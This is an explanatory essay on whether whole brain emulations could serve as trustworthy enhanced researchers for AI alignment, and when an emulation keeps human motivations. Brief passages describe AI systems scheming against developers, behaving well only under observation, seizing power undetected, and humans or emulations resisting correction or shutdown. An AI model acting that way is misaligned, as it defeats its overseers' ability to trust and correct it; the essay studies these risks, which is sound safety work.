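# Whole brain emulation as enhanced human labour for AI safety, and when emulations keep human motivations

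## What is a brain emulation, and why might one do safety work?

Whole brain emulation means reproducing a particular brain's causal workings in software, in enough detail that the program behaves as the brain would. Older writing often calls it uploading. The running program, treated as an agent, is called an emulation, and the biological person whose brain supplied the data is called the original. A good enough emulation would remember the original's childhood, have the original's skills and want roughly what the original wanted. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet.

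Some writers on AI risk hope that emulated researchers could work on keeping advanced AI under human control, faster and in greater numbers than biological researchers can, while still caring about what humans care about. The last condition matters most, because a fast, copyable researcher whose aims nobody can vouch for is more or less what these writers already fear.

### From a preserved brain to a running program

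*How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*, the script of a 2023 video by Liu and Writer, divides brain emulation into three steps. The first is to get the necessary information out of a brain. In the usual version, technicians cut a preserved brain into very thin slices and image them under a microscope. In the second step, software turns the scan into a model by tracing each neuron and the connections between neurons, and assigning to each a rule for how it responds to its inputs. The third step is to run the model on a computer.

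The program also needs a body, either a robot or a simulated body in a simulated place, because a brain with nothing to perceive or move would do little that anyone could recognise. Eth and colleagues count the body and its environment as a separate requirement, alongside scanning, translation and computing, in a 2013 paper that 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* draws on. Emulation is usually pictured as starting from a preserved brain, but they also thought that much might depend on tiny probes that gather data inside a living one.

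Current AI models are built differently. Developers start with a network of mostly random numbers, feed it large amounts of text and other data, and adjust the numbers until the outputs score well. Further training rewards the behaviour they prefer. Any aims the model ends up with come from this process rather than being copied from a person. An emulation's structure comes from a brain that already worked, so its builders might not need a theory of how brains produce thought. 80,000 Hours suggests that scanning and simulation would limit progress more than neuroscience would.

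A language model trained on one woman's letters and recordings might imitate her conversation very well without being an emulation of her, because the training copied her outputs without modelling her brain. Behaviour also matters. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* requires a program to behave "truly as a human" even over long timescales, far beyond an afternoon of convincing chat, though it allows for the oddity of being a human who runs on a computer.

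### The problem these researchers would work on

The alignment problem is, roughly, how to build AI systems far more capable than people without losing control of them. Training rewards a system's visible behaviour, and a system can behave well under observation for reasons that would lead it to act differently once it had the power to act freely. The most informative test would be to give a superintelligence (an AI well beyond the best humans at nearly everything) a real chance to take over and see whether it declines, but nobody can run that test safely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* distinguishes two ways to avoid failure. "Victory" means avoiding loss of control and still getting the main benefits of superintelligence, while "costly non-failure" means avoiding it by giving up some of those benefits.

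How hard this is depends partly on technical facts that no one can choose, such as which kinds of training produce AIs that scheme against their developers. Carlsmith calls those facts the problem profile. The range of problem profiles that a civilisation could cope with is its competence profile. The overall chance of not failing is then a weighted sum:

P(not failing) = Σ P(problem profile) × P(not failing, given that profile)

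People can work only on the second term. He thinks the aim is to raise it where the expected gain is largest. Insisting on safety under the worst conceivable profile may be a poor use of effort, though he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the true profile is extremely hard.

For what competence consists of, he offers a simple model. Each AI developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range, and three "security factors" bear on whether it does:

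- Safety progress widens the safety range. Examples are better control over an AI's motivations, tighter limits on what a rogue system could do, and a world that is harder to attack.
- Risk evaluation locates the frontier and the range, and forecasts where the next step will put them. Tests for dangerous capabilities belong here, and so do structured safety arguments.
- Capability restraint holds development back when the next step would leave the range. It can come from one company's caution, from agreements that the parties can verify, or from a government's enforcement.

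With many developers, one careful company is not enough, because a careless rival can still cause the disaster and the fear of being overtaken pushes everyone to take more risks. Carlsmith therefore also counts shared assets, such as published research, common testing methods and international norms. He adds "backdrop capacity", a catch-all for how well a civilisation functions generally.

AI safety work is mostly thinking. Humans and AI systems can do some of it today. More advanced AI may be able to contribute later, and so may what Carlsmith calls enhanced human labour, which is human labour of much higher quality than any available now. Emulation is one form of enhanced human labour, along with biological interventions and brain-computer interfaces. Carlsmith defines emulation as copying the brain's cognitively relevant computational structure in a way that preserves both human abilities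 and human motivations.

Emulation stands out in this list because it combines the speed and copying of software with human motivations. Its operators can copy an emulation and, given the hardware, run it faster than a brain. A thousand copies of one alignment researcher, each running at ten times human speed, would do ten thousand researcher-years of work in a calendar year. These numbers are only an illustration, and a thousand copies of one person will tend to get stuck in the same places. A biologically enhanced researcher can't be copied or sped up like this, because she still thinks at the speed of neurons and takes decades to raise. Advanced AI does offer speed and copying, but its developers have to instil acceptable motivations by methods they do not fully trust. An emulation inherits human motivations "by default". If the copy is faithful, it has the person's values as well as their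 skills, so nobody has to write those values down.

Carlsmith counts an emulation as AI labour if it is too crude to preserve the person's motivations, even though it was copied from a human brain. He also doubts that human motivations are enough to make a very powerful agent safe.

He treats access to enhanced human labour as a "waystation", an intermediate goal from which the rest of the route should look much easier. His list also includes a global pause in frontier AI development and automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that take over much of the research. Reaching one waystation can also help with reaching another. His companion essay *AI for AI safety* lists helping to unlock enhanced human labour as one use of AI labour. A narrow scientific AI that speeds up emulation research would be one example.

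### Where the idea came from

The safety argument came after the idea of uploading. Economist Robin Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* focused mainly on how cheaply copied workers would affect wages and population. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared AI with human intelligence enhancement in a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk. That same year, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published the technical roadmap that most later descriptions of the three steps follow, including Liu and Writer's.

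Shulman (2010), in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour groups of related copies of emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought such groups could raise the risk of overriding human values, but that their internal coordination could also help solve global coordination problems. Both possibilities matter for safety work, since capability restraint is largely a coordination problem.

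Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses whether it would be good for emulation to arrive before other forms of machine intelligence. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, adapts his discussion in its profile of the subject, and three of the considerations it lists favour emulation. People have long experience of human minds, so they may understand an emulation better than an alien design and be better able to prevent unintended behaviour. An emulation would probably have motives similar to those of the brain it came from. Its development should also be easier to foresee, because researchers will very likely emulate simple animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* before they emulate people, which gives society some warning.

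None of the three is secure. Familiarity with human minds helps most when an emulation is unaltered and lives in something like human circumstances. 80,000 Hours itself says it is unclear whether human motives would last in a strange digital environment, and that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel in any case. The warning from worms helps only if someone acts on it.

80,000 Hours also describe three drawbacks. Emulation is itself a form of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, so research that speeds up emulation also brings transformative AI sooner, which could be very dangerous. The brain data gathered along the way could help others build neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain without copying a person, and which Bostrom considered less safe than other AI. A later transition to still more capable AI might also be needed anyway, so that humanity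 would have to survive two dangerous transitions when it might have faced only one. 80,000 Hours conclude that work on emulation could be extremely valuable for someone who is pessimistic about other forms of AI and thinks the research makes it substantially more likely that emulation comes first. They are not sure that speeding it up would be good overall, and they are also concerned that emulation could create artificial sentience, which brings its own problems even if the risk from AI falls.

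### Halt first, then enhance

MIRI's leaders believe the first half of that conditional about as strongly as anyone does. In an undated policy statement, MIRI said its research leadership put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response. MIRI (2024) announced in January that it would prioritise policy and public communication over research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity's understanding had changed drastically.

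Only two notes to that announcement describe what should happen during the halt. According to one, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability", but should pursue cognitive enhancement, for example by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. According to the same note, people at MIRI differ in how much hope they place in alignment research, so this proposal is better read as Yudkowsky and Soares's view than as the institute's programme.

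The reason in the other note is that regulators who had halted AI would struggle to tell when it had become safe to resume. Soares's alternative was for researchers to stop trying to build general AI from scratch and pursue emulation or enhancement, where, according to MIRI, the risks are far lower and the criteria for success much clearer. The point about criteria has some force, because it is easier to define a successful emulation of a given person than a safe superintelligence, though checking that an emulation meets the definition is a separate problem.

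Yudkowsky and Soares give a later and fuller version of the plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They still insist that shutting down frontier AI development must come before human enhancement. They argue that even greatly enhanced researchers could not solve alignment during an AI race, though a large number of them might if they had years or decades. People who dislike the idea of enhancement can still support the shutdown. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) returned to the subject and again argued for an international prohibition.

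This version no longer includes uploading. The supplement refers to biotechnology, and its companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, collects literature on embryo selection, gene editing and brain-computer interfaces. The argument from motivations remains. It holds that humans come "pre-aligned", with the same basic prosocial drives and with reasoning that other humans can usually follow. But in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made that argument about people with living brains, enhanced modestly and slowly, inside well-designed institutions. Their confidence does not necessarily extend to an emulation running at many times human speed.

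Supporters sometimes offer a more general argument for enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), tsvibt (2025) applies Bostrom's reversal test. If making people less intelligent wouldn't lower the risk of extinction, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then raising it probably lowers the risk. Someone who thinks the main problem is the speed of AI development can reject the first premise, because less intelligent people would also build dangerous AI more slowly. The argument is stronger if AI development is halted, which tsvibt takes Yudkowsky to be assuming.

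Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, also from 2025, is more doubtful that the world will manage such a long pause. He sees a second way to get enhanced labour, which is to use AI to develop emulation quickly. This might need a shorter pause, because emulation is the only form of enhanced human labour he knows of that isn't bound by biological limits on speed and scale. It would still need considerable restraint, and he thinks it unwise to rely on either route.

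### Why would enhanced humans succeed where good AIs fail?

Carlsmith prefers what he calls an "alignment MVP" (from the start-up term "minimum viable product"), an AI that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He reasons that if humans could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build this less capable AI and then have its help with the rest. Enhanced human labour becomes relevant if this approach doesn't work, and it can fail at two points.

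People may be unable to build an alignment MVP because they cannot give an AI motivations they can trust. A faithful emulation of a capable researcher would avoid this problem, because it would keep the motivations of the person it was copied from.

Or people may build the alignment MVP and find that it is not enough. The case for emulation then looks much weaker, because the AIs that failed were already trustworthy, fast, easy to copy and as good at research as the best humans. An emulation of the best living researcher would have no further advantages. Carlsmith says in a footnote that anyone who expects even an alignment MVP to fail needs "some story about why your enhanced human labor would do better".

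Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhanced humans could help with alignment through better judgement. Their supplement compares today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not tell the feeling of having the answer from actually having it. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. On a problem where the first attempt must succeed, that would help more than any number of extra hours of work. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work in practice.

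That story does not apply to a plain emulation, which has the original's judgement and blind spots and only gets through more thinking in a year. Gaining the benefit that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would require improving the emulated mind as well as copying it, and every alteration makes it somewhat less safe to assume that its motivations are still the original's. The case for unaltered emulations is therefore strongest where the obstacle is a lack of trust in AI motivations, and where people of roughly today's ability could solve the problem if they had enough time.

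## When does an emulation count as an enhanced human and not an AI?

In a footnote, Carlsmith counts an emulation as enhanced human labour only if the copying preserved human motivations, and otherwise as AI labour, regardless of the hardware it runs on. He adds that emulations must also "suitably retain" their human-like motivations over time. He does not say how to classify an emulation that starts with human motivations and later loses them, but by the same reasoning it becomes AI labour.

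An emulation can therefore change from enhanced human labour to AI labour within months, without anyone editing it, because of what it learns. An AI with very humanlike motives is still AI labour if its developers trained those motives into it. Carlsmith classifies systems by where their motivations came from, and he doesn't consider trained motives worse for that reason, since an inherited motive can be worse than a trained one. People put a lot of deliberate effort into shaping an AI's motivations, and he thinks this may be easier, at least in many respects, than building an emulation with the right ones.

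### Is it true by definition?

The rule makes "emulations have human motivations" true by definition for the emulations it counts as enhanced human labour. That is harmless in a classification, but it would be a mistake to use it as a reason to expect a planned emulation to be safe.

Suppose a project scans ten volunteers and gets ten running programs, seven of which keep human motivations. By definition, only those seven are enhanced humans. But all ten talk like the volunteers, and the operators don't know which are which. They need to find out how often their method works, which programs it worked for, and how long those programs will keep human motivations. The definition can't answer these questions, because they are about the results of a particular scanning and modelling process.

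"Human motivations" is also ambiguous. It could mean motivations that some actual person might have, or those of the particular person whose brain the project scanned. People who find emulation reassuring often seem to also mean good motivations, of the kind one would want in a powerful agent doing this work.

An emulation can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. A perfect copy of a cruel person, for example, would have the original's motivations, but not good ones. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay whose author worked with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, considers an emulation with slightly wrong update rules, the rules by which experience changes neurons and synapses. The essay compares the likely result to the effects of chronic drug exposure, which can leave a person recognisably similar but with altered learning, emotional regulation and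 personality. Plenty of living people take drugs that change their mood and outlook, and nobody doubts that their motivations are human. Such an emulation would be within the human range but would no longer want quite what the original wanted. Worse errors might push it into states that no biological brain can reach, and then it would be doubtful whether it was still human.

As Carlsmith words it, an emulation needs only human motivations, so it seems to qualify if its motivations fall within the human range. Some of the things people want emulations to do require more than that.

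### What each use requires

The most common proposal is to copy people whom others already trust and run the copies during a critical period. The evidence for trusting such a person is her record, perhaps twenty years of admitting mistakes and turning down chances to abuse her position. That record is evidence about the emulation only if the emulation keeps her own motivations. If its motivations were human but not hers, her record would give us no more reason to trust it than to trust a stranger. Her motivations also have to be good, and her record is the only evidence that they are.

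An emulation's motivations can meet a lower standard when its research is supervised. If it checks proofs or proposes experiments, and other people can verify the results, then motivations within the human range might be enough, as they are for a new employee whom nobody knows well. The standard rises as the checking gets weaker. An emulation that judges whether a new AI is safe to release needs good motivations if nobody can check its judgement.

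Researchers could also study an emulation as a working example of human values when designing other AIs. For this purpose, the emulation's values need to fall within the human range, and copying a particular person faithfully is useful mainly because it guarantees that they do. One person may be unrepresentative, though, so researchers might have to scan several. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is sceptical that this is worth doing, because language models trained on human writing already contain a rich model of human values, and researchers can interview living people, whereas current scanning methods would kill the person scanned.

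An emulation has to match the original most closely when it acts as that person's agent, and even a perfect copy can fail at this. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay proposing that AI should learn to imitate one particular person, attributes this to indexical desires, which refer to whoever has them. Many human desires are of this kind. If the original wants to own her house, an accurate copy will want to own it too, and they can't both have it. To serve her, the emulation's concern would need to stay centred on the original, which the essay suggests is achievable for some people but not all.

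The same author believes in aligning one agent to one person, but not in aligning an AI to "human values". That seems too strict for safety work. Most people who disagree about almost everything else would still prefer that an AI not kill them, and a researcher can work towards that without sharing their other preferences.

### The 2008 ladder of success

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap lists increasingly demanding success criteria for emulation. These help show how far a project must get before an emulation could meet each standard, though they were not designed to classify motivations.

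| Rung | What the project has achieved | Standard it could first meet |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some scale, with their properties and interactions | None |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a whole brain | None |
| 2. Brain database | A database of the scanned components, ready to simulate | None |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | A simulation with basic activity typical of the species, such as sleeping or waking states | None |
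| 4. Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of typical human behaviour and learning | Motivations within the human range |
| 5. Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills | The original's motivations |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job | No further standard |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the kind the original brain would have | No further standard |
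| 6c. Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person | No further standard |

An emulation can reach a level without meeting the standard listed beside it. An individual emulation only has to resemble its original's brain more than anyone else's, and a person can change a great deal while still resembling her former self more than she resembles other people. Somebody who remembers her children perfectly but has stopped caring about them could also pass the roadmap's test of memories and skills.

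No rung is defined by good motivations. A generic emulation at rung 4 might happen to have them. From rung 5 onwards, a project can try to get them by choosing a good original, which is the main practical reason to want an individual emulation. The top rungs add less to the classification. Social role-fit concerns performance, and an AI with no human ancestry could also hold down a job. Consciousness and personal identity matter a great deal for how to treat an emulation, but classifying it requires only the motivations that guide what it does.

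Learning first appears at rung 4. Most existing demonstrations of brain emulation leave it out, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. They model forward dynamics (how neurons respond from moment to moment) but hold the connections between neurons at fixed strengths, without the update rules that would change them. A human emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. A project could therefore reasonably announce a brain emulation before reaching the point where any of these standards applies.

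Researchers still consider the criteria unfinished. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports on a meeting held by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds speculative technology. One group there planned a successor to the roadmap and stressed the need for clear success criteria. Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation presented a condensed list of eight criteria. The aim is to build a model of a particular animal that can reproduce one of that animal's memories. Such a model would roughly reach rung 5 for one memory, but we would learn little from it about what the animal wanted.

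### Measured brains and generic brains

Carlsmith's rule is easiest to apply to a full scan of one person in which researchers have measured every parameter that matters, including those that govern learning. If the emulation runs properly and its motivations last, it counts as enhanced human labour. Which parameters matter is a question for neuroscience, but not all of the data need to come from the person being emulated. People may differ mostly in how their neurons are connected, and their update rules may be similar enough for researchers to work them out largely once and then adjust them using each person's genes.

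An emulation of a generic human brain is harder to classify as an enhanced human or an AI. Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey described one way to make such an emulation in a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). He would simulate how a brain grows from a single precursor cell to produce a standard "blueprint" brain, then tune it towards an individual using data such as EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp.

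Before the tuning, this brain isn't a copy of anyone, so there is no original whose motivations it could keep. It might still have human motivations. It would then seem to count as an enhanced human under Carlsmith's rule, since its motivations would come from human biology rather than from a training target. But it would have no record to consult. It would also presumably have no upbringing, and much of what adults care about comes from the lives they have led. Somebody would have to raise it, and it would become a new person whose character nobody could know in advance.

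Tuning with EEG would probably not fix this. A scalp signal averages over very many neurons, and many different arrangements of synapses could produce the same signal. The tuned brain might match a volunteer's brainwaves but share few of her commitments.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Real brain scans will have gaps, and the obvious way to fill them is to train the missing parts until the emulation works. The post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* gives the main argument that this training undermines the reason for wanting an emulation.

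An emulation project has little data that identify the mechanisms inside a neuron, but plenty on whether the system behaves sensibly or completes a task. The project may be tempted to use the behavioural data to train the unknown parts until the system behaves correctly. But many different mechanisms can produce good behaviour, and only some of them are the human ones, so it is much easier to find a part that works than to find the one in the original brain. Each trained part therefore tends to make the emulation more capable but little or no more accurate as a copy.

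The damage would be worst in the parts that govern learning. The post describes a hypothetical emulation that is just like a human over 30 seconds but then slowly diverges, because training selected its learning algorithms for being as effective as human ones. It starts with the original person's memories, but it learns everything afterwards through algorithms that didn't come from that person.

Suppose a scan records the circuits that make a researcher uncomfortable when colleagues disapprove of her, but doesn't show how experience strengthens or weakens them. The engineers try various rules for this and keep the one that makes the emulation best at research. That rule might also slightly weaken the discomfort with each success. In the first interview, the emulation would be as considerate as the researcher was. After a year of successes, she might no longer care what anyone thought of her,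 though none of the engineers intended this.

The practice already exists for simpler brains. The post cites two 2024 models of the fruit fly, one in which Lappalainen and colleagues fitted parameters to performance on a task, and another in which Cowley and colleagues fitted them to functional behaviour. That is a sensible way to study a fly's vision, since the research didn't rely on the fly's character.

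The best reply is that machine learning can be trained to match the brain itself rather than to be useful. A commenter on the same post quotes a plan from a 2025 report on the state of brain emulation. Researchers would begin with small animals, such as the worm *C. elegans* or larval zebrafish, where they can map the connections and key molecules and record how the neurons respond. A model would learn to predict a neuron's electrical properties from its structure. Once validated, it could estimate those properties in large brains, where recording from every neuron isn't feasible. Some of this inference already works, since Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength in mouse cortex.

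A trained model used this way serves more to measure the human mechanism than to replace part of it. Its errors are mistakes about how that mechanism works, and more data should reduce them. With enough recordings, including some of how the circuit responds when researchers deliberately disturb it, a wrong account of the mechanism would eventually lead to a wrong prediction, and the researchers could reject it.

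This is a strong reply to the argument if the missing part is forward dynamics, but it is mostly a hope so far if the missing part is update rules. The post's author objects that synapse size gives only one electrical parameter, and that the plan has no convincing method for the slower changes in gene activity and cell shape over minutes to days. The data are also hard to get, because the imaging methods that show single synapses in detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't watch the same synapse for a week. The objection is therefore best supported for update rules, where the second half of Carlsmith's rule, keeping human motivations over time, is most vulnerable.

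Neither side has an experiment that settles the matter, but Foresight Institute records a proposal that comes close. A working group at the 2023 workshop wanted to remove information from artificial neural networks, imitating the losses of an imperfect scan, and then use machine learning to restore their function. The researchers would have the advantage of knowing exactly what they had removed. The group's milestone was restored performance, but a more informative test would compare the restored parts with the missing ones, then train the original and restored networks further to see whether they stay alike. If networks that perform equally well at first regularly diverge, the gap-filling argument would look much stronger.

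Under Carlsmith's rule, an emulation with trained parts could count as either an enhanced human or an AI. A project that fitted a few electrical properties to neural recordings could reasonably claim to have copied a person, but one that trained the learning rules on task performance could not, even if its emulation was pleasant to talk to briefly.

### Imitating a person without copying the brain

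A faithful emulation may be very expensive to run, so its operators might want to distil it, which means training a smaller network to reproduce what it does. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* tentatively suggests that distilling the next few seconds of someone's responses would cost little compared with creating the emulation. It presents distilling how a person's thoughts and beliefs develop over months or years as much less certain. Generating the training examples for that might require running the full emulation through years of subjective experience, which would be slow and may wrong the emulated person.

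Whether the smaller network counts as an enhanced human or an AI depends heavily on what it learns from. If the brain divides into cleanly separable regions, operators could train a replacement for each region on the detailed activity of its neurons, and the result would resemble a scan with its gaps filled in. If they instead train one network on conversations, the result is an AI that imitates an emulation. It counts as AI labour because its motivations came from training, even though it arguably learned partly from a human.

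The "lo-fi" proposals do not use a faithful emulation. Rao describes hi-fi approaches as building a digital brain fully, or almost fully, from biological models, whereas lo-fi approaches work from partial data, animal models or other technology. According to Foresight's grant programme, the appeal is that extensive recordings of behaviour or neural activity might yield a useful model for less than a full emulation would cost.

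The 2023 workshop produced a concrete version for mice. Researchers would record video and audio of a mouse's whole life, then infer an artificial network that could have generated that behaviour, to serve as its virtual twin. When the mouse was two years old, they would compare its reactions to new tasks with the twin's, and scan its neural connections to verify that the two were functionally equivalent. The group estimated that this would cost around $10 million. The scan is the most valuable part here because it provides evidence beyond behaviour.

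A year later, another working group proposed mimicking a subject's behaviour and inferring internal structure without relying on low-level detail. Rao's summary of the workshop lists "human-like aligned AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most of what people can) among the possible benefits of this lo-fi approach. It also lists the difficulties of covering all the relevant behaviour and staying reliable in unfamiliar situations. These difficulties cast doubt on whether the AGI would be aligned. A recorded life contains very few occasions when someone could have seized enormous power undetected, so a model can match the recordings closely without anyone learning what it would do on such an occasion.

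*Alignment as uploading with more steps* defends imitation as a gradual form of uploading and addresses a difficulty it credits to Yudkowsky. Predicting what a person will do can be harder than being that person, just as an actress who can play anyone convincingly must understand more than her characters do. Training a system to predict a human might therefore produce one that is cleverer than the human, has its own aims, and only imitates the human.

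The essay proposes making the prediction easier by giving the system rich data from the person's brain. If the data were up to date, the system could read off a choice the person had already made. The trainers would therefore supply older and older data as training went on, so that the system had to model how the person gets from one state to the next. They would also start with an untrained network rather than an existing large model, to avoid starting with something already cleverer than the person. The idea is ingenious but untested. According to the essay, the largest obstacle is ensuring that the system has to model only the person and not the world around her, which would need a very carefully controlled environment.

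A lo-fi model counts as AI labour until somebody can show that it has recovered the person's mechanism. The 2024 workshop suggested that lo-fi recordings could still help to correct a hi-fi emulation.

Imitations that are good only briefly could still be used. One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* expects the research to produce snapshots that behave like a person for some number of seconds, and suggests combining many of them to work through a larger problem. Resetting each snapshot before it diverged would stop drift from building up. But it would also stop the snapshot from learning anything, and research usually takes longer than a minute. The post's author doubts that a one-minute human would be much more useful than a current language model.

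### Editing a faithful copy

A faithful emulation can stop counting as an enhanced human if its operators later edit it. Carlsmith says that enhancement methods in general become much less useful if they warp human values too much, but he gives no threshold. Tools cause little trouble, since an emulation that writes a program to check its algebra is in the same position as a living mathematician with a computer, as long as it understands why the program works. Changing the circuits it thinks with is riskier, because small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, and making someone much more intelligent is a far larger intervention.

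Some edits would make an emulation safer but stop it from counting as an enhanced human. Carlsmith observes that humans may be reasonably nice but are not especially "corrigible", meaning willing to let others correct them or shut them down. An operator might edit an emulation until it accepted being switched off without complaint. That willingness would come from the operator rather than the original person. In this respect, the emulation would be closer to an AI trained to behave, and the original person's good character would no longer be evidence of what it would do.

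## What must a copy include for the person's motivations to come with it?

An emulation keeps the original person's motivations only if the copy includes whatever in the brain produces them. There is decent evidence that this is something physical and durable. Surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes cool a patient until the heart and the brain's electrical activity stop, and patients who recover well wake up with their memories and character. Ongoing electrical activity therefore can't be storing them. But a cooled brain keeps its receptors, hormones and half-finished chemical reactions as well as its wiring, so we can't learn from these operations which of these a copy could leave out.

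### From milliseconds to weeks

A brain works and changes on several timescales at once, and a scan of preserved tissue misses something different at each.

The fastest is forward dynamics. Every neuron holds a voltage across its membrane. Signals arriving at its synapses push the voltage up or down, and if it rises far enough the neuron fires a spike, which travels to the next set of synapses. All this takes milliseconds. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the basic equations in 1952, and in simplified form they come down to one line:

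C × dV/dt = I − Σ gᵢ × (V − Eᵢ)

V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and I is the incoming current. Each g is the conductance of one kind of ion channel (a protein pore that lets charge through), and E is the voltage that channel pulls V towards. A scan shows the shape of the cell, which gives a fair estimate of C and of where the inputs arrive. It doesn't show the values of g, and two neurons with the same shape can fire quite differently if their channels differ.

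Short-term plasticity makes a recently active synapse stronger or weaker for hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. In the standard model, by Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram, the size of each response is A × u × x, where A is the synapse's full strength, x is the share of its transmitter still available, and u is the share of that available transmitter that a spike releases. Each spike reduces x and briefly raises u, and then both recover. The size of a synapse in a scan is a reasonable guide to A, but a still image doesn't show how quickly u and x recover.

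Over minutes to hours, experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others for the long term. Many models describe this with a rule that has three factors:

Δw = η × e × d

How much a synapse's strength changes depends on a learning rate, a fading trace of the two neurons' recent activity together, and the level of a chemical such as dopamine. A scan gives the synapse's strength at one moment, but not its update rules, which include the learning rate, how long the trace lasts, and how this particular synapse reacts to dopamine.

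Neurons rewire over days to weeks by growing new synapses and pruning old ones. Genes switching on and off drive much of this rewiring, and sleep, stress and hormones affect it. The scan shows the wiring only on the day the brain was preserved. Microscopes can follow some synapses near the surface of a living mouse's brain for weeks, but not in enough detail to identify the molecules that made one synapse grow and another disappear.

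### What microscopes miss

Electron microscopy, the usual way to map synapses, shows only shapes. Different receptor proteins look the same under it, so researchers can see that two neurons meet but not how the second one will respond. They can tag proteins with antibodies first, but only one or two kinds in each slice.

Expansion microscopy identifies molecules better than electron microscopy does. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel and swell it to 16 or more times its original width, so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, and then stain chosen proteins with fluorescent antibodies. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the alternatives to electron microscopy for this reason. Current methods can distinguish four to six proteins in one pass and perhaps twenty with repeated staining. But the human genome has something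 like 150 genes just for receptors that respond to neuropeptides (small protein fragments that neurons release as signals), in addition to those for ion channels, dopamine and serotonin receptors, and the enzymes that control learning.

A project wouldn't have to stain for every protein. It could identify each cell's type from its shape and a few markers, then look up the remaining proteins in an existing atlas, built by measuring gene activity in similar cells. The atlas would give the typical chemistry of each cell type, but it wouldn't show whether years of stress or medication had changed the number of receptors on a particular person's neurons.

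### Emulations that can't learn

An emulation without update rules is often called frozen, and most current models are frozen. For example, BAAIWorm, one of the most advanced simulations of the worm *C. elegans*, reproduces crawling with connection strengths that never change.

Many good scientific questions can be answered with a model that doesn't learn. A modeller who wants to know how a fly starts grooming, for example, needs only a few seconds of accurate behaviour. The accepted definitions don't require learning either. Zanichelli and colleagues require a minimal brain emulation to cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, include different cell types, and run at the timescale of spikes. A model could meet all these requirements without ever forming a memory.

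The other reason is lack of data. A model of learning has to match recordings from before, during and after the learning. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded a whole brain at single-neuron resolution in any animal, even briefly. The best recordings cover about half the worm's nervous system and about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain. They usually last minutes to hours. Calcium imaging, which tracks activity through a fluorescent dye or protein, often takes only 1 to 30 readings a second.

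The nearest human comparison to a frozen emulation is probably Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus on both sides to surgery in 1953. He could hold a conversation and remember his childhood, but he forgot new events within minutes. He was still polite and had preferences. He could also pick up new motor skills with practice, which means much of his brain was still learning. A frozen emulation, which could not learn, would be considerably worse off.

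Such an emulation might display the original's motivations fairly well for a short time. She would still have her attachments, because years of learning had already built them into her synapses, but they would no longer change with experience. A colleague could deceive her every morning and she would trust him again each afternoon. If the builders also froze the chemical state of her brain, she would stay in whatever condition she was in when technicians preserved it, which was probably not her usual one.

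### What wanting depends on

Much of human motivation starts in small, evolutionarily old structures deep in the brain. The hypothalamus helps regulate hunger, thirst, temperature, sex, aggression and parental care. Cell groups in the brainstem send dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline to very large areas of the brain. Dopamine is the best studied of the three. Some dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, which makes dopamine a plausible candidate for d in the learning rule above. Dopamine also affects how hard an animal will work for something in the moment.

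Motivations also depend on the body. Fat cells release the hormone leptin, and a low level signals starvation to the hypothalamus. The few children born unable to make leptin are hungry almost all the time, and daily injections of it bring their appetite close to normal. A perfect copy of a brain could therefore still be desperate for food if its simulated body did not supply leptin.

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains how these parts produce motivation by dividing the brain in two. The larger part, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, learns from scratch. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that monitor the body and the senses. These circuits steer the learning part with signals that act as rewards and corrections. On this account, a child comes to want to impress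 her physics teacher because some innate circuit rewards certain kinds of approval, and her cortex learns that physics is a way to get it.

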